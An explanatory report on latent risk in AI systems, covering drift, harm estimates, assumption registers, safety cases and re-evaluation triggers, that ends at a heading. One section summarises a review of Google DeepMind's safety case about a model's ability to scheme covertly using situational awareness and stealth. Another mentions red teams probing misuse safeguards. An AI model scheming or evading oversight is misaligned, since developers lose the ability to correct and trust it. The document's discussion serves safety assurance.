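# Latent risk in AI systems: how hazards that are dormant at release can grow, and how to catch them early

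## What latent risk is, and why tests at release cannot rule it out

A latent risk in an AI system is a risk that is small or unseen at a given time and can grow as the system or its environment changes. Such risks can arise in a hospital alarm that predicts which patients will deteriorate, a chatbot, or a program that books travel for someone. Tests may show that the risk is acceptable at release, but that judgement may no longer hold months later if the patients are different, the supplier has replaced the model, or staff have stopped checking the output.

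The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) as a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. In a passage on measurement in the chapter *Framing Risk*, NIST observed that a risk can be "latent at a given point in time" and grow later, as the system adapts and evolves. NIST also noted that measuring a risk early in a system's life may give a different result from measuring it late, and that a developer and a customer can see different dangers in the same model.

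NIST is now revising the framework. According to the notice at the head of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these removals affects the sentence on latency. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reported that industry groups wrote to the Commerce Department in February 2026 asking it to keep the core structure, and that they described the planned changes as "targeted modifications". In August 2026 NIST's site still had the 2023 text, so anyone who relies on the sentence should cite version 1.0 by number.

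### Risk, hazard and two senses of "latent"

NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, and either can change. Wrong answers have more serious consequences when software acts on them automatically than when a clerk reads and discards them, so risk can grow even if the error rate stays the same.

A hazard is a property of the system or its setting that can cause harm under some conditions. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) starts from a similar definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety guide, which defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and risk as a function of the probability and severity of that harm. A dormant hazard's activation condition is the circumstance under which it starts to cause harm. The paper mentions evidence that standard object detectors, of the sort a self-driving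 car might use, recognise light-skinned pedestrians better than dark-skinned ones. A car with such a detector has this hazard from the day it is sold, but how much harm results depends on where people drive the car and who is walking there.

Here, "AI system" means the model together with its instructions, tools, memory, safeguards, data feeds and the people who operate it. Schnitzer and colleagues use the term only for the software and call the larger whole an "AI application". The broader meaning suits latent risk better because a change in any of these parts can activate a hazard in another. Two organisations usually share control of the parts. The provider supplies the model, and the deployer uses it in a particular setting. NIST noted that the developer often does not know how customers will use a system, while the deployer may not realise that its use creates risks the developer never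 considered. As a result, both can do competent work and still miss a hazard.

People use "latent" for two kinds of risk that call for different work. In the first, the hazard is already present at release but nobody has seen it. Biased training data is an example, and a harder search before release might have exposed it. In the second, the risk really is small at release but can grow later, so even a perfect test result would go out of date. Data drift, a change in the inputs a system receives, is an example. Schnitzer and colleagues class it as a hazard that arises during operation, whereas they trace bias in training data to the collection and preparation of the data. Better testing helps with the first kind of risk, but only observation after release can catch the second. Many real cases combine a weakness that was always there with a circumstance that used to be rare.

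Latent risk also differs from residual risk, which NIST, following another ISO guide, defines as the risk that remains after treatment. A residual risk may be known, estimated and formally accepted by a manager. But the estimate applies to the conditions under which it was made, so an accepted residual risk can also be latent if those conditions can change. A latent risk that nobody has noticed will not be listed as a residual risk.

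### Reason's latent conditions

Accident researchers found this pattern in other technologies a generation earlier. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, traced several disasters in high-risk industries to delayed-action failures, which people had committed long before anyone could recognise an emergency (*The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, 1990). Each disaster, he argued, needed many causes at once, all of them necessary and none sufficient alone, and the operators at the controls usually supplied only the last one.

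The operators at Chernobyl set off the explosion by breaking plant procedures and switching off one safety system after another. Reason called such acts active failures, which have a direct and usually short-lived effect. Latent failures come from designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, and he compared them to resident pathogens, which a body carries without symptoms. In later work he wrote of latent "conditions" and acknowledged that the decisions behind them need not have been mistakes. This matters for AI because a design choice that is sensible for one set of users can become a hazard for another.

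His picture of how defences fail became known as the Swiss cheese model. Several barriers stand between a hazard and a victim, and the diagram shows each barrier as a slice of cheese and its weaknesses as holes. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random, with harm following when they all happen to line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* attributes latent holes to poor management decisions and flawed technology, and active holes to errors and violations by front-line workers.

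Much of this applies to AI. A deployed language model also has layers of protection, such as training to decline certain requests, a filter on its output, limits on its tools and a person who reviews the result. If two layers each miss 10% of failures, and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. The causes of a failure also tend to be remote from the person who encounters it. For example, a nurse might trigger a failure by accepting a wrong recommendation that stems from training data someone else chose years before.

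AI failures are less random than human errors. A pharmacist who overlooks an error one day may well catch it the next, but copies of one model share their weaknesses, so an input that gets past one copy will tend to get past the others, however often people send it. A filter built on the model it guards may also share that model's blind spots. In the extreme case, both layers miss the same 10% of inputs and the filter adds nothing. The holes in AI defences also tend to move for a reason, such as an update, a new group of users or an attacker looking for them, and such causes are easier to watch for than chance.

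### How a small risk grows when the model stays the same

The layered picture leads to a simple estimate of the harms to expect in a month:

harms = uses × share of uses that meet the activation condition × failure rate under that condition × share of failures that no safeguard catches

A hypothetical assistant answers questions about over-the-counter medicines. It sometimes gives the adult dose when the patient is a child, so the activation condition for this hazard is a question about a child. At release, nearly all users ask about themselves. A year later, a popular website for parents has linked to the assistant, and the parents phrase their questions in ways that the automatic check on answers handles poorly.

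| | At release | A year later | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses per month | 10 million | 40 million | × 4 |
| Share that meets the activation condition | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | × 10 |
| Failure rate under that condition | 20% | 20% | none |
| Share of failures not caught | 10% | 30% | × 3 |
| Harms per month | 2 | 240 | × 120 |

At release, the assistant receives 100 questions about children each month. It gets 20 wrong, and 2 of those errors get past the check and cause harm. A year later, the model is unchanged, but it receives 4,000 such questions a month and gets 800 wrong, and 240 of those errors cause harm.

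Growth in traffic explains only a fourfold increase in harms. Harms per million uses have also risen thirtyfold, from 0.2 to 6. A team that watched overall accuracy would barely notice, because the share of answers free of this particular error falls only from 99.9998% to 99.998%. Re-running the old test on children's doses would show no change, since the failure rate there is still 20%. The example also exposes a gap in NIST's sentence, which ties the growth of latent risk to systems that adapt and evolve. This model did neither, so the definition has to include the environment as well.

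The estimate gives an expected number of harms, but failures with a common cause arrive in bursts, so the real count may stay at zero for months and then jump. The estimate also leaves out severity, which can change too; a full measure of risk would multiply the number of harms by their severity. Finally, deployers rarely know all four factors. They can get the number of uses from logs and a failure rate from tests, but they will count questions about children only if someone has thought to look for them. The share of failures that escape every safeguard is even harder to measure, because by definition nobody saw those failures at the time.

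### What a clean test result leaves open

Suppose a provider runs *n* independent tests before release and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper confidence limit on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms, and using ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*, gives *np* ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. The upper limit is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

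After 3,000 clean tests, a failure rate of up to about 1 in 1,000 remains possible. At 10 million uses a month, that could mean up to about 10,000 failures a month. Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many clean tests. The medicine assistant gives a wrong children's dose in about 1 of every 500,000 uses at release, before the check, and a provider would need 1.5 million clean tests to lower the limit to that rate.

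Random testing is also a poor way to find this hazard. If testers drew 3,000 questions at random from the traffic at release, there would be about a 97% chance that none were about children. A tester who had thought of children could instead write 14 questions about them and have a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong dose. Guessing the activation condition is therefore far more effective than adding more random questions. For hazards that nobody has guessed, testers can conclude little from a clean result beyond the bound given by the rule of three.

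Even that limit assumes that the tests are independent and that the grader catches every failure, which is often not true of AI tests. If the 3,000 tests are really 100 templates with 30 trivial variations each, and the system responds the same way to every variation of a template, the provider has in effect run 100 tests, and the limit is 3%. Even with 3,000 independent tests, a grader that misses half the failures doubles the limit to about 1 in 500.

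For latent risk, the rule's most important assumption is that the test cases are a random sample of the inputs the system will meet. Questions that the provider's own staff wrote are not such a sample, and NIST cautioned that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in operation. Even if the provider drew its tests at random from real traffic in the month of release, the result would bound the failure rate only for that month's traffic. Once the parents arrive, the tests are no longer a sample of what people ask, and the provider cannot calculate a new limit from the old one without information about how the traffic has changed. More testing at release would not help, because few of the relevant questions existed then.

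### How much of the catalogued risk comes after deployment

Nobody appears to have measured what share of AI harm comes from risks that were latent at release. The nearest large count covers risks that experts worry about. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks and classifies most of them by when they occur. It places 62% after deployment and 13% before it. The remaining 25% span both phases or have no stated timing.

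The 62% figure suggests that most of the risks people have recorded involve harm that a provider cannot observe before release. It does not measure the share of risks that are latent, because many risks that occur after deployment are obvious before it, such as fraud with a voice-cloning tool. The entries also come from overlapping frameworks, so a common concern may be counted many times, and the repository records neither likelihood nor severity. Slattery and colleagues add that their timing categories simplify a process in which developers deploy, monitor, retrain and update in cycles.

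The catalogue's coverage is also uneven in areas where the use of AI is changing. Only 7% of the frameworks include risks from interactions between AI systems. A deployer who checked its system against a typical framework at release would find nothing about these risks, but might face them a year later after connecting its system to someone else's.

### The objection from hindsight

One objection to the concept of latent risk is that it can be applied to any accident after the fact. An investigator can go back through the records until some old decision looks like a dormant cause, but organisations that never have an accident have made many similar decisions. If every failure counts as latent in retrospect, the concept doesn't help a deployer predict failures or decide what to do about them.

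Accident research gives the objection some support. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out that the assumptions in an accident model shape the analysis and therefore its results. Heinrich's domino model of the 1930s represents an accident as a row of five falling dominoes, four of which mainly concern the person involved. Investigators who use it will tend to find a careless worker, while those who use Reason's model will tend to find a management decision, perhaps for the same accident. Reason himself later cautioned that the search for causes remote in time and place from an accident could go too far. An old decision may have been a necessary condition of the disaster and still be useless as a warning if similar decisions are everywhere and mostly do no harm.

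A claim of latent risk should name its activation condition beforehand, so that it can be proved wrong. No evidence could disprove the claim that "the assistant may behave unexpectedly in new contexts." A testable claim would be that "the assistant gives adult doses for children about one time in five, and the release estimate fails if such questions pass 1 in 50,000." Someone can count the questions and check the answers, and if the questions become more common but the doses are right, the claim was wrong. To use such a claim, a deployer needs a baseline, which is a record of the system's behaviour at release to compare with its later behaviour. The deployer also needs a validity boundary, which states the conditions outside which the release evidence no longer counts, and a re-evaluation trigger, which is an event or measurement fixed in advance that requires a new test.

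The strength of the reply depends on how many activation conditions people can foresee. According to SAFTENG's *Safety Thought of the Week*, a safety engineering site's summary of his 1990 paper, Reason held that it is virtually impossible to anticipate every local trigger, though some could and should be anticipated. He thought anyone with enough access and knowledge of the system could assess its resident pathogens. This suggests that AI developers, too, could search for weaknesses systematically and anticipate triggers where possible. Schnitzer and colleagues propose a standing list of hazards to work through during development, modelled on the lists that machinery engineers use, though their initial version mainly covers deep neural networks. Developers can use such a list to find weaknesses without predicting what will trigger them. The objection still applies to anyone who discovers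 a latent risk only after the accident. For hazards that no one identifies in time, deployers have to rely on general monitoring and the ability to stop the system.

### Where the change comes from

Four kinds of change can alter the factors in the harm formula, and they differ in who causes them and who can notice them.

Data can change without anyone deciding to change it. NIST warned that the data behind a system may change over time, "sometimes significantly and unexpectedly". This is called data drift. In concept drift, the relation between the inputs and the correct answer changes. For example, the same symptoms may point to a different disease once a new virus is spreading. A deployer can confirm that either kind of drift has done damage only with labels (the true outcomes or correct answers), which often arrive late or never.

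Updates to the model or its instructions are deliberate, though the deployer may have no say in those the provider makes. An update that improves average performance can still make some cases or behaviours worse, which is called a regression. The deployer may then want to return to an earlier version, called a rollback, if the provider still offers that version.

A system can change after its release tests if it continues to learn. In fine-tuning, someone, often a customer with a narrow purpose, trains a released model on additional data. Some systems also accumulate memory between sessions, so two copies with identical models can come to behave differently.

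The way people use a model changes as new users arrive, as users bring longer or harder tasks, and as they stop checking answers that have usually been right. It changes most sharply when a deployer turns a model that answers questions into an agent, a system in which the model takes a series of actions with tools. An error that once produced a bad paragraph can then lead the agent to delete a file or send a payment.

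## Recording at release what safety depends on

A deployer can keep its baseline, validity boundaries and re-evaluation triggers in an assumption register, a table with one row per hazard. Each row records what keeps the hazard dormant and how to tell if that changes.

A hypothetical hospital's emergency department sees 6,000 patients a month. A language-model assistant reads each patient's description of their symptoms, along with the vital signs from the bedside monitor, and suggests one of five urgency levels. A nurse then accepts or changes the suggestion.

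### From the system boundary to the baseline

The hospital starts by drawing the system boundary, a list of the parts that the release evidence covers: the model version, its written instructions, the monitor feed, the screen that shows the suggestion, and the nurses. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, which describes a process for the US Department of Defense, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) also ask developers to record the expected use and foreseeable misuse. Safety may also depend on things outside the boundary, such as the supplier's habit of announcing updates, and the hospital records these in the register as assumptions.

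The release record also lists the hazards, including those that everyone judges negligible. A hazard often scores low only because the condition that activates it is rare, and that condition can become more common. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) advises organisations to start by measuring the most significant risks, but also to document the ones they will not or cannot measure.

For each hazard, the hospital records the activation condition and the assumption that keeps the hazard dormant. The assumption is usually that the condition will rarely or never occur. If the assistant misjudges children, the activation condition is the arrival of a child, and the assumption is that nearly all patients are adults. The hospital records the assumption as well as the condition because the assumption is the part somebody can check every week.

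Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a similar record for machines such as self-driving cars and drones. Engineers would write down the conditions under which each learned component should work, such as sensor quality and weather, and the properties its output should have. They would keep these statements in versioned documents and update them as the model, its data and its setting change. An investigator could then see which assumptions were in force on the day of an accident. The paper is a research agenda and does not test the proposal.

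Each assumption then needs a measurement, a threshold and an owner. The owner should hold a named post, see the measurement and have the authority to order a new test.

The last step is to record the baseline. NIST asks for documentation of the test sets, metrics and tools, and for measurements in conditions similar to those of deployment. The hospital also needs to record the usual values of the quantities in its register, such as the share of patients who are children and how often nurses change a suggestion. The second figure has to come from a pilot, because it can't be measured until nurses see suggestions. If the nurses in the pilot are keen volunteers, they may check suggestions more carefully than nurses will later.

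### Three ways of finding hazards

The easiest way for a team to start is to go through a hazard taxonomy, such as the one Schnitzer and colleagues propose, and check whether each entry applies. Kapusta and colleagues expect that a shared database of common AI hazards would make this work faster and more consistent. A taxonomy reminds people of hazards that others have already seen, but it will miss local ones, such as one hospital's monitors dropping the oxygen reading when they restart, and whole classes of risk that its compilers did not consider.

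Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely each harmful chain of events is and how bad the result would be. Nuclear engineers use it, for instance, to estimate the probability of event sequences that lead to core damage. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which assessors start with the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular domains, and its affordances, meaning the actions its surroundings make possible. They trace causal paths from these aspects of the system to harm in society. They then place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is no failure history from which to calculate more precise estimates. They record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

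This method ranks hazards, which a taxonomy does not, and gives a team the quantities it needs to set thresholds. Its numbers are less reliable for AI than for a power grid. An engineer can combine the known failure rates of generators and breakers, but a neural network does not divide into such parts, and fine-tuning or a new release can change how it decides. Broad bands also hide growth, since a risk may rise fourfold and stay in the same band. Wisakanto and colleagues themselves warn of "unknown knowns", latent risks that blind spots in the assessment method hide until conditions that nobody modelled arise in deployment.

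Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas describe in their *STPA Handbook* (2018), treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as a patient dying in the waiting room. Then they draw the control structure, showing who or what directs each process and what feedback they receive. For every control action, they ask whether harm could follow if someone omits it, takes it in the wrong situation, takes it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Finally, they look for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action.

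In the triage example, the critical action is the nurse's choice of urgency level. One unsafe version is a low rating for a very ill patient. This could happen if the nurse has seen hundreds of sensible suggestions in a row, the queue is long, and the screen does not show that a reading is missing. No component has broken down in the ordinary sense, so a method that looks for failed parts could easily overlook this scenario, while STPA leads analysts directly to it.

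STPA gives no probabilities, however, so the hospital can't use it to decide which of 50 scenarios to measure first. Analysts can use it to establish that a wrong suggestion would be dangerous, but they need testing to find out which inputs produce one. The control diagram also goes out of date when someone adds a tool or removes a person. It is sensible to use a taxonomy for the first list, STPA for the interactions between people and software, and probabilistic estimates to decide where to put effort. This suggestion is based on how the methods work, and a comparative trial might show that some of the steps add little.

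### A register for the triage assistant

The following register is an illustration. All its figures are invented.

| Hazard | Activation condition | Assumption | Measure and baseline | Threshold | Owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant misreads children's vital signs | A child arrives | Patients are adults | Cases under 18: 0.5% | Alert if more than 2% in a week | Senior triage nurse |
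| Assistant treats a missing reading as normal | Monitor feed drops a field | Readings are complete | Cases with no oxygen reading: 1.5% | Alert if more than 4% in a day | Clinical engineer |
| Nurses accept wrong suggestions | Nurses stop checking | Nurses judge each case themselves | Suggestions that nurses change: 9% | Alert if below 6% in a month | Head of nurse training |
| Assistant misunderstands translated accounts | Patients use a translation app | Accounts are in English or come through an interpreter | Accounts from an app: 0.2% | Alert if more than 1% in a month | Patient services manager |
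| New model rates urgency differently | Supplier replaces the model | The tested version is in use | Version number in each reply: the tested one | Any change | Head of IT |
| Wrong suggestion moves a patient down the queue with no nurse involved (scored negligible) | Someone connects the assistant to the queue software | Suggestions go only to the nurse's screen | Programs that read the output: 1 | Any addition | Head of IT |

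The 2% in the first row comes from working backwards through the harm formula. Before release, the hospital tried the assistant on the records of 1,000 children and found 30 dangerously low ratings. That is a rate of 3%, but the 95% upper limit is about 4.3%, so the hospital plans with 5%. It also assumes that nurses miss one in five of these errors. At the baseline share of 0.5%, the department sees 30 children a month, and about 0.3 uncaught errors result. The managers decide that their approval should lapse if the expected number passes 1.5 a month, which happens when the share of children reaches

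1.5 ÷ (6,000 × 5% × 20%) = 2.5%

This figure is the validity boundary for the row. The alert is set lower, at 2%, to leave time to respond. If the share of children rises by 0.25 percentage points a month, the hospital has two months between the alert and the boundary. But if a nearby children's clinic closes, the share could pass both figures within a week. Such a closure should therefore trigger a re-evaluation, whatever the weekly count shows.

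The length of the counting period also matters. In a normal week the hospital sees about 1,400 patients, of whom seven are children, and chance alone will almost never raise that number above 28, the 2% threshold. If the hospital applied the same threshold to daily counts of 200 patients, five children would set off the alert, which would happen by chance about once a year. Measures that vary more by chance need proper statistical alarms.

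Some rows use only an indirect measure of the assumption. If nurses change fewer suggestions, they may have stopped checking, or the suggestions may have improved. A breach in the third row therefore does not by itself show that anything is wrong. When one occurs, the head of training has experienced nurses re-judge a sample of cases without seeing the suggestions.

### How registers fail

Many assumptions, such as "Staff use the assistant appropriately", are too vague to measure. A useful test is whether two people, given the same week of records, would agree on whether the assumption held. The assumption in the first row passes if the hospital records ages reliably. "Nurses judge each case themselves" fails on its own and is usable only when paired with the rate of changed suggestions and the follow-up sample.

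Other registers have thresholds but no baseline. Suppose the hospital had picked a round number and set an alert for any week in which nurses change more than 10% of suggestions. If the normal rate is 9%, chance alone will trigger the alert about one week in eleven, and staff will learn to ignore it. But if the normal rate is 2%, it could quadruple without triggering an alert. Without an earlier record of the normal rate, nobody can tell whether the threshold is too strict or too lax.

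Dropping hazards because they scored low is probably the worst mistake in handling latent risk. The last row scored close to zero because the assistant had no connection to the queue software. If the hospital had deleted that row, an IT team that added the connection a year later to save nurses some typing would have had no reason to ask anyone about triage safety.

Deployers can group hazards that share an assumption, because a register that listed every conceivable hazard separately would run to hundreds of rows and nobody would read it. For example, protection against dozens of possible accidents depends on the suggestions going only to a nurse's screen, and one check on which programs read the output covers them all. A low score is a good reason to choose a simple measurement, such as a question on the form for software changes. Where no measurement is possible, the row can record that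 fact, as NIST advises, and name someone to reconsider it.

### Safety cases and their upkeep

Unlike a register, which only lists conditions, a safety case explains why the system is safe when they hold. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common format, in which a claim is a statement that can be true or false, evidence is something like a test result, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

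The hospital's main claim might be that the assistant does not increase the number of very ill adults who wait too long. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that the assistant rates at most 1% of such patients too low, and that nurses correct four in five of those errors. A test on past records supports the first of these, and an exercise with nurses supports the second. Each also depends on assumptions listed in the register. When an assumption fails, the hospital can trace the argument up from it to see which claims have lost their support.

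Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where the justification for a system's safety changes little until the next design change or certification. Lee and colleagues give several reasons why AI does not fit this pattern. Developers discover a model's abilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. Evaluators often have no agreed right answers and can only compare the system with an existing one. A supplier may also change the model without notice, so the owner cannot freeze the configuration it assessed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) still listed as a research question when and how developers should update a case after deployment.

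One option is a dynamic safety case, which would link its claims to live measurements so that the case changes with the system. Lee and colleagues sketch software that would update the case after each round of testing, a second tool that regulators could use to check the case, and a registry of approved versions.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, first issued in 2020, defines a more concrete tool, the safety performance indicator. This is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. Crossing the threshold is evidence that the claim is false, even if no one has been harmed. At the hospital, the share of errors that nurses catch in exercises, with an alert below 80%, is such an indicator because it directly tests one of the claims. Average waiting time is only an ordinary performance figure, since it may get worse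 for reasons unrelated to the assistant and may look excellent while nurses miss half of the assistant's errors.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a safety case that includes a plan for keeping it up to date after release. A hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if its safeguards failed. Before release, a red team (people paid to get round the safeguards) measures how much effort it takes to get round them, and the developer uses the result to estimate the risk. After release, the red team keeps testing and follows new methods on social media and black markets, as real attackers would. The developer must repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access before the estimated risk reaches a fixed threshold.

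In this argument, the developer claims that it can correct a problem within one month, and that its evaluations put an upper bound on the risk one month ahead, even if the safeguards suddenly stop working. If both claims are true and the bound is below the threshold, the risk stays below it too. The hospital's gap between 2% and 2.5% works the same way. Clymer and colleagues say that the month is an arbitrary stand-in for however long a real developer would need. Their risk estimate also draws on experts' judgements, so the continuous signal may look more precise than it is.

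Another weakness of live measurements is that they test only the claims someone has attached them to. A measurement can also stay within its limits after it has stopped measuring anything useful. For example, if nurses learn to recognise the exercise cases, they will keep catching four in five errors in the exercise even if they catch fewer on the ward. People still have to reread the argument from time to time and check whether each indicator would change if its claim were false.

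### What reviewers found missing in Google DeepMind's case

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined that safety case by the standards of other safety-critical industries.

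The reviewers found no adequate statement of when the safety case would stop being valid. DeepMind limited it to the model's "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers called this boundary informal because it was not tied to anything measurable. They would expect a boundary to specify the model version, deployment context and capability level at which the argument fails. They also found no defined triggers for re-evaluation, and suggested using model updates, jumps in capability, changes in deployment scope and new threat intelligence. They wrote that without such a mechanism, even a well-built case "degrades silently".

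Part of the problem was an unclear system boundary. The reviewers could not tell whether the case covered only the model or also its tools, memory and surrounding software, or what would happen when the system was updated. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. When the boundary is this unclear, nobody can tell whether a later extension to more staff or more tools falls outside it.

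The case, which was limited to four months, relied on the model having poor situational awareness (its grasp of its own circumstances) and limited stealth. Barrett and colleagues pointed out that situational awareness, and the planning and creativity that stealth requires, also make a model more useful, so the developer would be working to improve them during those months. They wanted the case to state which observed behaviour would make it invalid. A time limit alone is not enough, since a strong successor might arrive in the second month.

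The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research, and they judged it as if it supported a decision. Their findings are therefore more useful as a description of what such a case needs than as evidence of how DeepMind manages its models.

### Fixed schedules and event triggers

A system can be re-evaluated on a fixed schedule or when a specified event occurs. A fixed schedule will eventually catch changes that nobody thought to define as events, such as a slow shift in who uses the system, but it catches them late. If a harmful change is equally likely on any day, a review every six months finds it after three months on average, and a quarterly review after six weeks. An event can trigger a re-evaluation the same day, but only if someone foresaw that kind of event and can observe it.

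Frequent reviews can lower the quality of evaluations, according to one developer. Anthropic's history of its policy updates (2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The company said the extra days had helped its teams better understand what the model could do, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Its reasoning is plausible, but a three-day delay is weak evidence for adding three months, and the company was judging its own lapse.

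Anthropic now combines the two approaches. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these reports go further than the system cards that accompany new models because they assess the overall risk. Much of the August *Risk Report* (2026) is structured as a safety case, with eight numbered claims about misaligned models, including one that the company's threat modelling is sufficient.

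Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis of a single model in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those already analysed models do, and the analysis is then due within 30 days. Both cases depend on Anthropic's own judgement and concern new or stronger models. If an existing model's users change, neither case applies, and the change may not be analysed until the next scheduled report.

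Barrett and colleagues, citing the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, report that Google DeepMind tests its models regularly and sets an alert threshold below each capability level it considers critical. If a model stays under the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will not reach the critical level either. That assumption would fail if, between tests, capabilities jumped by more than the gap between the two levels.

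The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* relied mainly on events to trigger assessments. It required one for a new frontier model. It also required one when the company significantly changed how it deployed an existing model, such as by opening it to fine-tuning, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably applied. This covers changes of use that Anthropic's two triggers leave out, but someone has to notice that an old report no longer applies.

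Triggers tied to public releases also do not fire while releases are paused, even though new users and new attacks keep reaching the models already in use. This gap became relevant on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever someone identifies a possible risk that nobody anticipated. The hospital would run a test before a new model version or a new connection to the output goes live, or immediately afterwards if the supplier gave no warning. If a threshold is breached, the hospital would test the claims that depend on it. Apart from any reassessment the law requires, it would review the whole register every three months, including the rows it scored as negligible,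 and ask the nurses about any changes in their work that no row covers.

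## How changing data and feedback make a working model unsafe

The hospital set an alert on the share of children among its patients because that share can rise without anyone changing the triage assistant. Every model built from past records has a similar weakness, because its users assume that new cases are like the ones its developers fitted it to.

### Inputs, outcomes and the link between them

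Let x be the information a model receives about a case, and y the correct answer. For an alarm that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, x might be a patient's temperature, pulse and blood results, and y whether the patient has sepsis. P(x) is how often each combination of readings occurs, P(y) is how common sepsis is, and P(y|x) is the probability of sepsis in a patient with given readings. The model estimates P(y|x) as it was in the training data.

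*Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a guide for radiologists, names three kinds of change. In a covariate shift, the purest form of data drift, P(x) changes, for instance because the average patient gets older. In a prior probability shift, P(y) changes, as when a disease becomes more common in winter. In concept drift, P(y|x) changes. For example, if radiologists agree to count as disease a faint shadow that they used to ignore, the correct answer for the same image changes.

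The three cannot vary independently, because P(y) is the sum of P(y|x) × P(x) over all possible inputs. If sepsis becomes rarer but looks the same in those who have it, the mix of readings changes, and so does the probability of sepsis at each reading. An alarm might flag 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without. If 10% of patients have sepsis, 1,000 patients produce 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so 47% of alerts are correct. If only 2% have it, there are 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so only 14% are correct. The alarm still catches the same share of sepsis cases, but nurses have much less reason to believe each alert.

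Many changes do no harm. A model's overall error rate is the average of its error rates on each kind of case, weighted by how common each kind is. A change in P(x) raises the overall rate only if it brings more of the cases that the model handles badly. Concept drift changes the error rates themselves, but it may not affect any decision. If doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 10%, a group whose true risk rises from 30% to 40% gets the same treatment as before. A smaller rise, from 8% to 12%, means that a group should now be treated, but it won't be because the model still predicts 8%.

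*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, sorts the causes of such changes into technology, population and setting, and behaviour. Several examples in its supplement involve no change in anyone's health. One model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the hospital switched data-management software, because the new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently. When US insurers moved to new diagnosis codes, the frequency of one in six diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell by over 20%. When Medicare changed its codes and payments for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately. A model that uses such records as facts about patients will be wrong about them, even though staff on the ward will have seen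 nothing unusual.

### A steady average and a failing group

In the hypothetical emergency department, 600 of the 6,000 monthly patients are over 75. New monitors drop fewer readings, which improves the assistant's suggestions for most patients. That year, more of the older patients start taking beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart, so a normal pulse is no longer good evidence that an older patient is well.

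| Age group | Patients per month | Wrong suggestions at release | Wrong suggestions a year later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 and under | 5,400 | 270 (5%) | 216 (4%) |
| Over 75 | 600 | 60 (10%) | 114 (19%) |
| All patients | 6,000 | 330 (5.5%) | 330 (5.5%) |

The error rate for older patients has almost doubled, but the overall rate has not changed. The overall rate can stay the same even when accuracy falls in every group. If the number of older patients had halved to 300, the department would be seeing fewer difficult cases, so error rates of 11% for older patients and 5.2% for the others would again have produced about 330 errors.

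Reporting figures separately for each group solves this only if someone has picked the right groups. A split by age reveals the problem here, while a split by sex probably would not. A split by medication would show it most clearly, but few hospitals would think of that before they knew about the beta blockers.

### The Epic sepsis alarm in 2020

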